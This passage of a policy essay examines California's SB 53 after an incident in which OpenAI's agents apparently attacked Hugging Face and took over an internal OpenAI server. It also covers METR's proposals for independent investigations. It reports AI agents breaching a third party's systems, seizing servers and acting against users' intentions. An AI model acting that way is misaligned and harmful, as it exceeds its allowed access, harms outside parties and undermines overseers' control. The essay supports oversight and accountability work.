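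An earlier draft of the bill would probably have made the attack reportable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that in July 2025, reportable incidents included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". That draft would also have made developers disclose any limits they placed on outside assessors before a release, and the committee proposed yearly audits from 2030. Legislators removed all of this by September, along with a $10 million maximum penalty. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

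Even the stronger draft would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which came one day after the company realised that its agents were responsible. It might have mattered more for the internal server that agents had taken over. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, so a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 20 July, and the public heard nothing until 5 August. But the report would have gone to the state confidentially, and the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident.

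Officials have fallen back on older powers. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced one too.

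On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's own server, which OpenAI had kept quiet about for a month.

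### Whether legal duties restore trust or replace it

The case for SB 53 is that it makes companies' statements checkable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies know most about their own technology and should design their own precautions, while the government checks what they claim. It acknowledges that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since gone to work for Anthropic, and one of its advisers for OpenAI.

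The Codex dispute partly supports them. The Midas Project made its accusation within days, using only OpenAI's public framework and system card. Before 2026, the group could have called the discrepancy a broken promise, but OpenAI would not have had to defend its legality. Outsiders could not check further, though, because OpenAI held the evidence about the model's autonomy. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

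Others would say that such laws replace trust. Someone who believes a system card because lying carries a penalty is relying on the attorney general rather than the company. Legal requirements also make good conduct weaker evidence of a company's commitment. In 2025, publishing a system card on release day was modest evidence that a company took its promises seriously, but now it may show only that the company is complying with the law.

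Researchers may still prefer reliable facts to trust, but they will have to judge a company's integrity by how it acts where the law sets no requirement. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's integrity from its decision to report break-ins that the victims had not noticed than from any document it files under SB 53.

### Proposals for compulsory investigation

None of these duties lets California send investigators into a company after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

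The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough inquiries would retrain a model without parts of its data to find out which part caused the problem. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. METR's researchers got six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model.

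METR addressed its proposal to the companies, which remain free to refuse. Jackson and Ford wanted something stronger but saw no easy answer, because nobody yet agrees on how to design or enforce outside monitoring.

In California, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. The bill would amend SB 53 to station evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. If it passes, outside assessors will no longer need an invitation from the company they assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorsed the bill, subject to technical fixes, and reported that Bonta is co-sponsoring it and that some OpenAI employees support it.
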